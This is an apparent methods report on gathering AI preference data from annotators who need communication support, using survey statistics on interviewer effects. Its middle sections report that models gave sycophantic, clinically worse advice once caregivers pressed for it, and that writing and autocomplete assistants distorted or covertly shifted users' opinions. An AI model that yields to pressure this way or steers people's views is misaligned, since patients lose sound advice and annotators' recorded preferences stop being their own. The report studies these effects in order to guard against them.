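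### After a failure

A failed picture test shows only that this channel did not carry the annotator's answers under these conditions. The annotator may still understand both outputs and have a firm preference. The helper may have acted in good faith, and whoever explains the result should say so.

The next step is to find another way for the annotator to respond. Elleseff's suggestions include eye gaze, switches, head pointing, adapted keyboards and partner-assisted scanning, in which a partner goes through the options and the annotator signals at their choice. A speech and language therapist can assess which of these suits the annotator's movement, vision and understanding. Scanning still involves a helper, who might pause longer at their own favourite, so it needs testing too.

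Another helper may also do better. In the Luz P. case, Sullivan wrote that an unreliable facilitator should not prevent Luz from testifying if the authorities could find a reliable one. But a new helper isn't reliable just because they are a stranger, and Elleseff advises testing them the same way. Trying helpers until one passes would make it more likely that someone passes by luck, so the project should report every attempt and confirm any success on another day.

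If the pair passes the picture test but the preference test reveals steering, the annotator may be able to keep the same helper, as long as the helper never sees or hears the outputs.

Before testing begins, the project should plan how to share bad results. One mother in the Finnish study greatly valued her child's facilitated messages, and school staff worried about how she would take more bad results. The researchers agreed with her to stop after the first task. When they reported the study's findings, the special school gave up facilitated communication, but the other school kept using it. A project can't decide what a family does at home, and Elleseff warns against suddenly removing all of a person's communication support. In its own dataset, the project should mark the author of the pair's earlier choices as unknown and store the test results with those choices.

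## Using language models as helpers or stand-ins

An annotator who can't rely on a facilitator may still be able to select a few letters with an eye-tracker or a switch, and a language model can expand those letters into a sentence. This avoids the risk of a facilitator steering the annotator's hand. But the sentence is a guess at what the annotator meant, and the annotator may accept it even if it is only roughly right. Developers can also use models to interview annotators, turn spoken comments into stored preferences, and predict the choices of people who can't answer at all.

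### Expanding a few words into a message

Speech often exceeds 150 words a minute, while some people who type through a communication aid manage about two, according to *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, an annotator needs ten minutes to type a 20-word reason for preferring one answer over another. Older aids save effort by predicting the next letter or word. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes two newer kinds of system. In one, users type only the first letter of each word. The other expands a single word into a full sentence, using the conversation so far and background information about the user.

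An annotator comparing the two answers about the train refund might type "b long". The model could expand this to "B is too long for me" or "I like B because it's longer", which record opposite choices. If only the wrong sentence appears, the annotator has to start typing again. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) note in *I, Robot?* that rejecting or editing a suggestion often takes disproportionate effort for people who type slowly. Frisch and colleagues add that users may accept longer predictions as they tire. Accepted suggestions are therefore the least reliable evidence of what annotators mean when they come from the people who most need suggestions.

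A model trained on the user's own messages should guess better, but it may learn only part of how they talk. Tobias Weinberg, who has used communication aids for over a decade, trained a model on seven months of his own messages and used its suggestions for three months. The model reproduced his multicultural way of speaking quite well. However, he had avoided swear words and some jokes while the software was logging his messages, and before training he removed expressions he didn't want the model to produce on its own. The result was a "well-behaved" version of him, though it also suggested intimate details at the wrong moments. This is the experience of one man, who types on a full keyboard and has no cognitive impairment. Still, a model that had never seen an annotator's ruder remarks might turn "b rubbish" into "I found B slightly less helpful".

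In an earlier study by the same group, some users of communication aids gave up some authorship to reply faster, while others worried about sounding inauthentic. Much of the pressure to reply quickly comes from conversation, where a joke that arrives a minute late is no longer funny. A project collecting preference data can wait for annotators to finish their answers.

#### Measuring what someone meant

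In laboratory studies of communication aids, participants often copy set phrases. This makes errors easy to count, but it leaves out the hard part, which is turning one's own thoughts into text. When people write freely, only they know what they intended. Frisch and colleagues suggest counting corrections, checking whether a message achieved its purpose, and having users review their logs to rate how accurate each assisted message was and how much control they had. These proposals still need testing.

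Corrections and ratings work only if people notice when a message is wrong, and there is good evidence that they often don't. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their views. One of three models then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People made changes only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the final version to their own paragraph.

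About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved. With a model's help, the same writers came across as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more extreme in their opinions (4.5 points), more optimistic and less angry. The shift was larger when the model had less to work from, averaging 10.5 points across 20 such scales when it saw only the rating and 4.8 when it rewrote the person's full paragraph. A communication aid that expands one word is much closer to the rating-only case.

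One objection is that Röttger and colleagues treat the unaided paragraph as the standard, although about half of those who preferred the model's version said it expressed their opinion better. For someone who can type only "b long", the unaided text is a poor record of what they think. But the writers approved text that made them seem more extreme, even though they generally disliked the idea of AI doing that.

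Warning a new group of writers about the distortions did not make them edit more, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. The researchers then had the model produce several drafts and used reward models, trained on the readers' ratings, to pick the draft closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of paragraphs that writers preferred to their own fell from 59% to 49%. A project that chooses its writing software by user satisfaction could therefore end up with software that represents writers' positions less accurately.

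#### Assistants that favour one side

Unlike the assistants in that study, the writing assistant in an experiment that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023 had instructions to favour one side. People were given the assistant and asked to write about whether social media is good for society. Both their writing and the opinions they gave afterwards moved towards the assistant's position.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since extended this work to other issues and to modern autocomplete, as Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports. An early version of their paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the views in the assistant's suggestions, and most didn't realise it. The final version came out in March 2026. The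 researchers told Scientific American that they had warned people about the bias before or after the task, but "nothing helped".

People can also feel in control while this happens. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), one participant disagreed with an opinionated assistant but accepted a few of its suggestions to see how it worked, while thinking about how to delete them. Several participants did recognise that accepting suggestions could take their writing in a direction they hadn't intended.

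In preference data, an opinion the software has changed is harder to detect than one it has misstated. If the software writes "I prefer B" for someone who prefers A, another question can reveal the mistake. But an annotator whom its suggestions have persuaded will choose B however anyone asks. The experiments tested people writing about public issues, and nobody has repeated them with annotators comparing chatbot answers. An annotator with no strong view about two answers to a refund question might be easier to persuade than someone with a settled opinion, but has less reason to keep reading the suggestions.

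### Conducting the interview

A language model can read both answers aloud, ask which is better and repeat the question without getting impatient. Unlike care home staff, it also has no job to protect. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with human interviewers by having students in a university seminar discuss politics with either the model or another student.

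The model and the students broke their instructions about equally often, averaging 72 and 64 violations per interview. The students were more likely to suggest answers, while the model was more likely to pass judgement on them, for example by calling someone's definition of politics "quite insightful". The model also often failed to follow up unclear answers, although it had followed them up in the researchers' own trials. The researchers took this as a reminder that small changes to a model's instructions can have unexpected effects.

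The study included only 11 interviews, and current models are far more capable than the one it used, so its error counts are of little use to a project starting now. The problem with praise is still worth checking for, and so is the reliability of speech recognition. All five people the model interviewed tried speaking their replies, but only one found that this worked well enough to rely on. The others could type instead, which many vulnerable annotators can't.

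#### One interviewer for everyone

Human supporters differ, and those differences are useful as a warning. In the hypothetical project, 60% of the 200 annotators would choose the short answer about the refund if nobody swayed them. If one supporter's group of 20 chooses it 75% of the time and another's 45%, the project has reason to look at what the two supporters are doing. The supporters' errors also partly cancel when the project combines their groups' choices.

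Now suppose one model interviews all 200 people and sways one in five of the 80 who prefer the long answer to choose the short one. The share choosing the short answer rises from 60% to 68%, and the Bradley-Terry score gap grows from 0.41 to 0.75. Comparing the groups would not reveal this shift, since it is about the same in every group.

Switching to another model may not help, because the three models Röttger and colleagues tested nearly always shifted readers' impressions in the same direction. A better comparison is with annotators who hear the same recorded script with no model involved.

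A uniform interviewer also does not affect everyone equally. In the same study, writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence from the model's help, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. If interviewing works similarly, a model would most influence the people who say the least.

A single model can also change partway through a project. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic voice that Weinberg had tuned to sound Argentine. After the company updated its software, the voice sometimes changed accent mid-sentence. A project should keep the same version throughout if it can, and otherwise record the date of every change. For ordinary comparisons, a project can avoid most of these problems by having software play fixed recordings of the question and the prepared explanations,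 and using a model only to recognise the reply.

### Turning spoken feedback into stored preferences

Commenting freely is less tiring than making dozens of comparisons, but a model then has to decide which preferences the comments express. Shankar and colleagues tested this with ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a user. The participants commented in their own words, and a model converted the comments into rules for the robot in three steps:

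1. It sorted the comments, together with information about the person's condition and daily life, into categories that occupational therapists use.
2. It inferred preferences about the robot's speed, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how close it should come. Each had a default, any exceptions and a reason. For example, a robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when approaching someone's side.
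3. It turned these preferences into yes-or-no decision trees that a robot could follow.

The whole process ran ten times for each person, and a second model picked the version with the fewest structural faults.

Giving comments took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds, while the pairwise comparisons were still unfinished after 30 minutes. Participants also found commenting less demanding than the comparisons on every measure of workload. An ordinary questionnaire was faster still, at 4 minutes 10 seconds. Commenting required less mental and physical effort than the questionnaire, but its average scores for overall effort and frustration were slightly higher, mainly because of one participant who had just finished the exhausting comparisons. The study is strong evidence against giving people like these long series of comparisons, but weaker evidence for replacing a short questionnaire with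 comments.

#### Whether the stored preferences were right

Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the decision trees and found no mistakes. The second model also did well at spotting faults the researchers planted. Both checks cover only the last step, so a preference that the first model misunderstood could pass them.

Other checks covered the whole process. Three occupational therapists judged that the rules reflected what the participants had said and posed no practical risks, and the participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them. But each participant saw only the rules made from their own comments. They might have been just as happy with someone else's, particularly if the rules were sensible for almost anyone. Asking them to pick their own rules from two sets would have been a stronger test. The researchers also couldn't compare the rules with results from the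 pairwise method, because nobody finished it.

The comments ranged from four to 226 words. Since every set of rules had to cover all three settings, the model had to supply much of the content for the person who said only four words. It could draw on the person's diagnosis, so two people who made the same remark might have different preferences stored. That may be sensible for a robot that needs a starting speed, but preference data should leave blank anything the person didn't mention.

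Participants needed a high-school diploma or equivalent, proficient English, the ability to watch the videos, and a comfortable way to give feedback. All of them could speak or type. These criteria excluded most people with substantial intellectual disabilities and people who communicate only through a limited set of symbols or signals. The software coped with mildly slurred speech, but Shankar and colleagues warn that recognition errors could carry through every later step for people with more severe speech difficulties. The results are encouraging for people who know what they want and can express it, but they don't apply to people who need help working out what they want.

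### Predicting what an absent person would choose

When someone can't answer in any form, a project could use a model instead of a relative to predict their choice. Most of the research concerns medical treatment, where human surrogates predict about 68% of patients' choices correctly. Some wishes are particularly hard for families to guess. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, 41.8% of respondents misjudged how much their partner cared about choosing where to die.

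*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a statistical "patient preference predictor" to 2007 and the formal proposal to Rid and Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, then using the results to predict what a similar patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a machine-learning version on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. The model predicted whether participants would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, and its predictions were more accurate than those of participants' own partners even when it used only demographic data.

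That is only slightly better than the usual figure for surrogates. If a model predicts a resident's choice from the choices of people of the same age and education, the prediction contains nothing new about the resident, and adding it to a preference dataset counts the other people's preferences again.

#### Learning from one person

Personalised predictors use what a particular person has written, said or chosen. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to speak for them in future decisions about resuscitation. They told it their values, then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each one, they made their own choice, saw the agent's recommendation and said whether they agreed. Their feedback shaped the next recommendation.

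The main result was 86.7% agreement, or 65 of 75 decisions. In nine of those 65, however, the agent recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then endorsed its recommendation. The agent matched people's original choices in only the other 56 decisions, or 75%. Always predicting that they would refuse resuscitation would have matched 43, or 57%, so the agent had learned something about them, but less than a reader might infer from the 86.7% figure.

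Those nine changes of mind weren't necessarily mistakes, because the agent explained its reasoning, and a good explanation can help someone see what they really want. But it can also lead them to give up a good choice. A person who has lost the capacity to decide can't object to a predictor's answer, so a project should judge the predictor by the choices people made before they saw its answer.

Giving a general-purpose model examples of someone's choices may not be enough for it to predict their other choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models that saw 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a transplant became little or no better at predicting the rest. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information. The kidney patients differed in only a few listed characteristics, however, while two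 chatbot answers can differ in far more ways. A project with 20 comparisons per annotator therefore probably can't match that accuracy, but the result is a good reason to test simple methods alongside language models.

#### When a prediction adds anything

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's messages contain real evidence of what they want, people can read that evidence directly, in context. If the messages contain no such evidence, a personalised predictor will still produce something plausible, based at best on what similar people prefer. Defenders of these predictors can reply that nobody has time to read ten years of messages, and that relatives are poor judges too. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* also stresses how distressing these decisions are for relatives.

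Marchegiani's argument is more persuasive for preference data than for medicine. Doctors have to make a decision, so even a weak prediction may be better than choosing at random, but a project can leave a comparison blank. A model could still help find passages in which the person praised or complained about an explanation, and the project can store those passages with the prediction.

A model's predictions also depend on which records it uses. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records reflect the institution's view and often contain little about what marginalised patients want. Care-home notes have the same weakness. If staff wrote that a resident was "difficult about medication", a model might predict that he would like an answer telling him to follow instructions, when he had wanted someone to explain the tablets. The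 project would then have a proxy answer from a staff member without knowing that it came from staff.

### Models that yield to caregivers

A model standing in for someone often gets its information from a relative or carer, who has preferences too. In October 2026, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested how models respond to such people. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidance about older adults, children and animals. A model playing a doctor or vet advised a simulated caregiver for up to five turns. In some conversations the caregiver only asked questions, while in others they pressed for a clinically worse option. The table shows how often advice that had been appropriate at first became inappropriate by the fifth turn:

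| Model | Caregiver only asked questions | Caregiver wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Another model judged the advice, and its ratings may overstate the effect. The caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points in the model's ratings of a sample of matched conversations. Two medical trainees who rated the same sample also found a clear effect, but a smaller one, of 20.0 and 16.7 points.

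In 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers also had the patient ask for the worse option. The failure rate rose by 35.4 points when the patient wanted it and 33.4 when an adult child did, a difference that could be due to chance. Who asks still matters, because a daughter who turns down a walking frame for her father may be making his choice for him. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or advised checking them, in only 12.6% of the first inappropriate replies and 17.5% of the final replies that were still appropriate.

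Telling the models to put the patient first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, it reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failures from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%.

Mishra and colleagues measured whether advice was medically sound, not whether models correctly guessed what patients would prefer. A project can test the second question itself by giving the model the same description of a resident twice, saying in one version that his daughter likes the short answers and in the other that she likes the long ones. If the model predicts "short" for 75 of 100 comparisons in the first version and 35 in the second, at least 40 of its predictions depend on the daughter's taste. It is safer to ask her what she has seen, such as "He gave up on the letter from the bank halfway down the page", and to leave her own preferences out of the description.

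### Safeguards

Whatever the model's role, the project should keep what the annotator actually typed, said or pointed to. Otherwise nobody can later tell the annotator's words from the model's. A record for the "b long" comparison might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw input | "b long", typed in 70 seconds |
| Suggestions, in the order shown | "I like B because it's longer"; "B is too long for me" |
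| Response | Chose the second suggestion, no edits |
| Check with cards | Pointed to A |
| Stored choice | A |
| Who answered | The annotator, with a model expanding the text |
| Software | Model version and full instructions |

Logging can make people censor themselves, as Weinberg did when he knew the software was recording his conversations. The project should therefore log only the comparisons, let annotators delete entries, and not collect their other messages by default.

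#### Suggestions on both sides

Software that suggests a sentence favouring A should also suggest one favouring B, of similar length and tone, along with "neither" and "something else". Randomising their order keeps one answer from always having the top position and lets the project measure how much position matters. Suppose that, in 600 comparisons, annotators choose the shorter answer in 66% of the 300 where its sentence comes first and 54% of the 300 where it comes second. The estimated effect of position is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least eight points.

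This won't detect a bias that is the same in both orders, such as one caused by a livelier suggested sentence for the short answer. To detect that bias, the software can replace the suggestions with cards people can point to in a random selection of comparisons. If people choose the short answer much less often with the cards, the suggestions or the change of format may be responsible. Testing cards with and without suggestions would separate the two effects.

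#### Checking the meaning another way

Reading the model's sentence back and asking "Is that right?" encourages an automatic yes. Asking the annotator to choose again in a different format is a better check. Someone who typed a preference can point to one of two cards placed in random order. Someone whose comments became rules for a robot can choose between a clip that follows the rules and one that breaks them. Someone who expressed a preference about long answers can compare a new pair of answers that differ mainly in length.

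If the two responses disagree, the project should keep both and mark the preference as unclear, because the annotator may have misread the card or changed their mind. A second model can't replace this check, because it can confirm that the stored preference follows from the words but has no better access to what the annotator meant.

#### Labelling predictions

A predicted answer, like a human proxy's, needs a label that stays with it whenever anyone copies or merges the data. It also needs a record of the evidence the model used and who supplied it. The project should test the predictor on annotators who can answer, using choices they made before seeing any prediction, and report its accuracy alongside the accuracy of always picking the most common answer. The model must be able to return "not enough evidence" instead of an answer.

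## Estimating how far helpers have shifted a dataset

An authorship test can show that one helper is steering one annotator, but a project also needs to know how much its helpers have changed the overall results. That depends largely on whether they push answers in the same direction. If they do, the total is biased, meaning it will be wrong however many annotators take part. Nudges in opposite directions roughly cancel, but they add variance, which makes the total less precise than expected for the number of annotators.

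Comparing helpers with one another can show how much their influence varies, but helpers who all steer annotators the same way will look alike. Olson and colleagues therefore warn that interviewers can bias answers even when the correlation they introduce is small.

### Helpers who pull in different directions

The intra-interviewer correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in answers associated with which helper was present. A ρ of 0 means that the answers of two annotators with the same helper are no more alike than those of any other two, and a ρ of 1 means that everyone with the same helper gives the same answer.

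Even a small ρ matters when each helper works with many people. The design effect is the factor by which helpers increase the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of annotators per helper. Dividing the number of annotators by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent annotators who would give an equally precise result. The hypothetical project has 200 annotators and 20 per helper. For one question on which 60% choose the short answer, the formula gives these results:

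| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error on the 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 200 | 6.8 points |
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 145 | 8.0 points |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 69 | 11.6 points |

A ρ as small as 0.02 means that the share choosing the short answer would typically be about seven points above or below 60% for any one supporter, even if each supporter saw thousands of people. With a ρ of 0.10, the typical difference is about 15 points.

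Recruiting more helpers is often the cheapest remedy. If 40 supporters each worked with five annotators and ρ were still 0.10, the effective sample would be 143 instead of 69, with no extra annotators.

#### Many comparisons per annotator

Most projects ask each annotator to judge many pairs, which adds another layer of clustering. Fifteen choices by one woman who dislikes long answers tell a project less about the population than one choice from each of 15 people. Elliott, West and colleagues (2022), in *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects, give a formula for surveys in which interviewers work within areas and respondents within interviewers. The same formula works for comparisons within annotators and annotators within helpers:

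design effect = 1 + ρ₁(JK − 1) + ρ₂(K − 1)

J is the number of annotators per helper, and K is the number of comparisons per annotator. ρ₁ is the share of variation associated with helpers, and ρ₂ is the share associated with annotators' own lasting tastes.

Suppose the project wants to know how often people choose the shorter of two answers, and each of the 200 annotators judges 15 pairs. If ρ₁ is 0.02 and ρ₂ is 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 5.98 + 1.4, or 8.38. The 3,000 comparisons are then worth about 358 independent ones. Different ways of expanding the project have very different effects:

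| Plan | Comparisons | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 helpers, 20 annotators each, 15 comparisons each | 3,000 | 358 |
| The same people, 60 comparisons each | 12,000 | 389 |
| 20 helpers, 10 annotators each, 15 comparisons each | 3,000 | 558 |

Quadrupling everyone's workload barely raises the effective number. With ten helpers and a ρ₁ of 0.02, it cannot exceed 500, however many annotators and comparisons the project adds.

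### How large helper effects are in surveys

Nobody has measured ρ for preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the correlation among RLHF annotators who share working conditions is also unknown, so a project has to start from survey figures.

*The anchoring method* reports that average correlations ranged from 0.002 to 0.02 in nine telephone surveys that Groves and Magilavy studied in 1986. With 20 interviews per interviewer, those correlations imply design effects of 1.04 to 1.38. A German survey on fear of crime had a higher median design effect, 2.0, mostly because of interviewers. In a large US telephone survey of health, the design effects for some states' average self-rated health were 10 or more, partly because each interviewer conducts so many interviews. An earlier check of more than 1,000 papers based on that survey found no sign that many of them had allowed for interviewer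 effects.

#### Which questions are most affected

According to RECENS's *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics, Anna Sára Ligeti et al* (2025), an announcement from a Hungarian research group, Stefkovics and colleagues compared 29,330 intra-interviewer correlations from 984 questions in ten waves of the European Social Survey, covering 28 countries. They found that questions were especially prone to interviewer effects if they were about attitudes or other non-factual matters, came late in the interview, or used showcards, which list the possible answers.

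Choosing between two chatbot answers is a non-factual judgement, and annotators may make many of their choices late in a long session. A project should therefore rotate the order of its comparisons, so that the same ones don't always come last. The finding about showcards is less clearly relevant, because a showcard usually lists a scale, whereas a pointing card stands for one answer and lets someone choose without speaking. Pointing cards are still worth keeping, but the project could check whether supporters differ more in sessions that use them.

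Annotators' age may matter too. *Interviewer Effects Among Older Respondents in the European Social Survey*, which used data from 13 countries, found larger interviewer effects among older people, particularly those aged 71 and above. Older people also tended to need more clarification, so interviewers have more to say to them.

Some of the correlation in these figures may come from where people live. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* reports that in three quarters of the countries in the survey's sixth round, interviewers visited an average of 1.26 regions or fewer. If people in one region think alike and one interviewer covers it, their similar answers will look like the interviewer's influence.

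A sensible planning range for preference data is therefore 0.02 to 0.10, though some questions could exceed it. *Bounding Interviewer Effects* (Dillon, Karlan and Udry, 2026) cites a study in which randomly assigned interviewers explained 30% of the variation in answers to a political question. At that level, the hypothetical project's 200 annotators would provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

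#### Asking the same people twice

In their own work, Dillon and colleagues instead used nine household surveys from Africa and the Philippines in which different interviewers had returned to a random sample of homes, normally 10%, and repeated some questions. These were about facts that should not change within a few weeks, such as the number of people in the household.

From the two sets of answers, they estimated a reliability ratio, the share of variation that reflects real differences between households instead of error. The result depends on how far one trusts the repeat interview. These are their figures for face-to-face surveys:

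| Question | Repeat interview trusted much more | Both interviews trusted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Household size | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Land owned or farmed | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Index of possessions | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Number of crops | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The direction of the errors varied by country. In the Philippines, repeat interviewers counted on average half a person more per household than the original interviewers, while in Mali the original interviewers counted half a person more.

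Dillon and colleagues also tested whether the errors were "classical", meaning random and unrelated to the true value. A larger sample can compensate for classical error when estimating an average. They rejected classical error for every question in the face-to-face surveys, while the telephone results were mixed. But the test uses the repeat interview as the true value, so mistakes in that interview could also make the errors look non-classical. The reliability ratios also count respondents' own mistakes as error, so a farmer who forgets a field one day lowers the ratio no matter who asks the question.

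These ratios are useful for preference data mainly as a warning. If interviewers can disagree about how many people live in a house, helpers can easily disagree about which answer someone preferred. A project can copy the method by repeating a random 10% of comparisons with a different supporter. Annotators will sometimes change their minds, so the project should also repeat another 10% with the same supporter. If 15% of choices change with the same supporter and 25% with a different one, the ten-point difference suggests a helper effect.

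### Assigning helpers at random

If each supporter works in a single care home, apparent differences between supporters may be differences between residents. *The anchoring method* calls the resulting correlation "spurious" because it comes from which people each interviewer met, not from anything the interviewer did. For example, interviewers on the day shift of a telephone survey reach more retired people, so their respondents report worse health. A manager who attributes this difference to the interviewers may retrain or criticise a good one.

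Having a computer randomly assign annotators to supporters solves this problem. The supporters' groups will then differ only by chance before the work starts, so any larger difference afterwards is probably due to the supporters. Survey researchers call this an interpenetrated design.

The hypothetical project could randomise supporters within groups of annotators, since assigning every annotator to any of ten supporters would be expensive and might frighten people. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* cites evidence that randomising interviewers within defined areas is feasible and does little harm to survey quality. The project could ask annotators which supporters they would accept, remove any with a stake in the topic, and pick randomly from the rest. It would then compare supporters only among annotators whose supporters were picked from the same list.

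The same approach can test whether familiar helpers have more influence than strangers. In *Family Planning for Strangers*, local interviewers first identified 641 houses where at least one of them knew a woman eligible for the survey. The researchers then randomly assigned each house to an interviewer who knew her, a local stranger or an outsider. Without this initial list of houses, the women interviewed by acquaintances might have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the interview.

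#### When helpers overlap only partly

If each home has a single supporter who works nowhere else, no calculation based on those data alone can separate the supporter's effect from the home's. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, a study of surveys in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Rajasthan, had the same problem because one interviewer covered each area. A project with this problem can still get a realistic margin of error by treating each home as the cluster, because differences between homes will include differences between supporters.

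A little overlap in who works where makes it possible to estimate the effects of supporters and homes separately. *Interviewer effects on non-response propensity in longitudinal surveys* used data in which some interviewers worked in several areas and some areas had several interviewers. A cross-classified model, which estimates one term for each interviewer and another for each area, could therefore separate the two effects. Two supporters who swap homes one day a week would create this kind of overlap.

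Having each annotator work with two supporters is better still. Suppose 40 residents accept both Maria and Tom. Each resident judges seven pairs with Maria and seven with Tom, with the pairs and the order of the supporters chosen at random. If residents choose the short answer 70% of the time with Maria and 50% with Tom, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points. The residents' own tastes can't explain the difference, because the same residents worked with both supporters. However, Maria's influence may persist when Tom takes over, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

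#### Estimating ρ from the results

With random assignment, a project can estimate ρ by comparing the spread between supporters with the spread that chance would produce:

ρ ≈ (observed variance / variance expected by chance − 1) / (b − 1)

In the hypothetical project, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012 between supporters' shares, or a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the shares' actual standard deviation is 15 points, the variance is 0.0225 and ρ is about 0.05.

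One question can't establish this well. With ten supporters, chance alone would produce a spread of 15 points or more about 5% of the time. If the true ρ were 0.02, a spread that large would appear only about 20% of the time, so the project would usually miss the effect. It should therefore combine many questions of the same type, such as all those that compare a short answer with a long one.

Random assignment can also fail. *The anchoring method* mentions interviewers who persuade different kinds of people to take part, and managers who give difficult respondents to experienced interviewers. A project should record the supporter it assigned and the one who attended. If many annotators switched supporters, comparing them by assigned supporter keeps differences related to why they switched from being mistaken for the supporters' influence, though it will usually understate that influence.

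### Anchoring when random assignment is impossible

A project that has already collected its data can't go back and assign helpers at random. Elliott and colleagues developed the anchoring method for this situation. An anchor is a known fact about each person that helps predict their answer but that the interviewer could not have influenced. For example, age is a reasonable anchor for self-rated health.

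The method fits two equations together:

anchor = average anchor + personal difference

answer = average answer + helper's effect + personal difference

The model allows the two personal differences to be correlated, but it includes a helper effect only for the answer. If one helper's annotators have unusual anchors, the model uses the correlation to estimate how unusual their answers would have been without the helper's effect.

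Suppose annotators first judge ten easy pairs alone with headphones, before meeting their supporters. They choose the short answer 60% of the time on average, but one supporter's group chooses it 70% of the time. When supporters then read out longer pairs, the average is again 60%, but this group chooses the short answer 75% of the time. If a ten-point difference on the easy pairs predicts a ten-point difference on the longer ones, the model predicts 70% for this group, and the estimated effect of the supporter is the remaining five points. If it predicts only a five-point difference, the model predicts 65% and the estimated effect is ten points.

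*The anchoring method* applies the technique to the US telephone health survey, using age, sex, race and having a degree to predict self-rated health. The figures below are ratios of the variance with interviewer effects to the variance without them, averaged across the 50 states and Washington, D.C.:

| Method | Average ratio | States where the estimate fell |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.06 | n/a |
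| Ordinary adjustment for the four characteristics | 1.85 | 61% |
| Anchoring | 1.51 | 88% |

Nobody knows the true ratios in this survey, so we can't assume that a lower estimate is more accurate. The paper's simulations are better evidence for the method because the researchers set the true values themselves.

The main difficulty is finding a good anchor. *The anchoring method* stresses that an anchor must be free of interviewer influence and strongly related to the answer, and that a clean estimate may be impossible without one. Age is probably a weak predictor of whether someone prefers a blunt refund answer to a chatty one. Choices that annotators made alone should be a better predictor, but some annotators can't choose alone. Such choices are also a poor anchor if a relative has spent years telling the annotator what a good answer looks like. The basic method assumes answers on a continuous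 scale, so A-or-B choices need an extended version. Even a good anchor can't account for unmeasured differences, which random assignment would balance out on average.

### Adding helpers to the Bradley-Terry model

In the standard Bradley-Terry formula, each choice depends only on the scores of the two answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the scores change with the annotator's state, such as stress, and a project can do the same for helpers.

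Because only the gap between the scores matters, the model needs a term for something that differs between the two answers, such as length:

P(A recorded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + h × d)))

Here d is 1 if A is the shorter answer and −1 if B is. Each helper has a separate h, which is positive if the helper pulls choices towards short answers. For the refund question, the score gap without any influence is 0.41, which gives the short answer 60% of choices. A helper with an h of 0.69 raises the gap to 1.10 and the share to 75%.

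The margin of error on that helper's gap would be about one point with 20 choices on one question. With 300 choices across many questions, it would be about a quarter of a point, or somewhat more because each annotator contributes several choices. The model should also assume that the helpers' terms vary around a common average, which pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards that average.

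#### What the data can and can't identify

Suppose one helper's annotators choose the short answer 75% of the time and another's 62%, which correspond to gaps of 1.1 and 0.5. Two explanations fit these results equally well:

| | True gap | First helper | Second helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers pull in opposite directions | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Both helpers pull towards short answers | 0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

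If no helper influenced the choices, 69% of annotators would choose the short answer according to the upper row, but only 55% according to the lower row. Collecting more choices with the same two helpers would never show which row is right. Software usually picks one solution by making the helpers' terms average zero, which implicitly assumes that the helpers have no shared bias. To estimate that shared bias, the project needs some choices made without a helper's influence, where h is zero by design.

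Each additional term needs its own kind of data:

| What the project wants to estimate | What it needs |
|---|---|
| How helpers differ from one another | Random assignment, or helpers who overlap enough |
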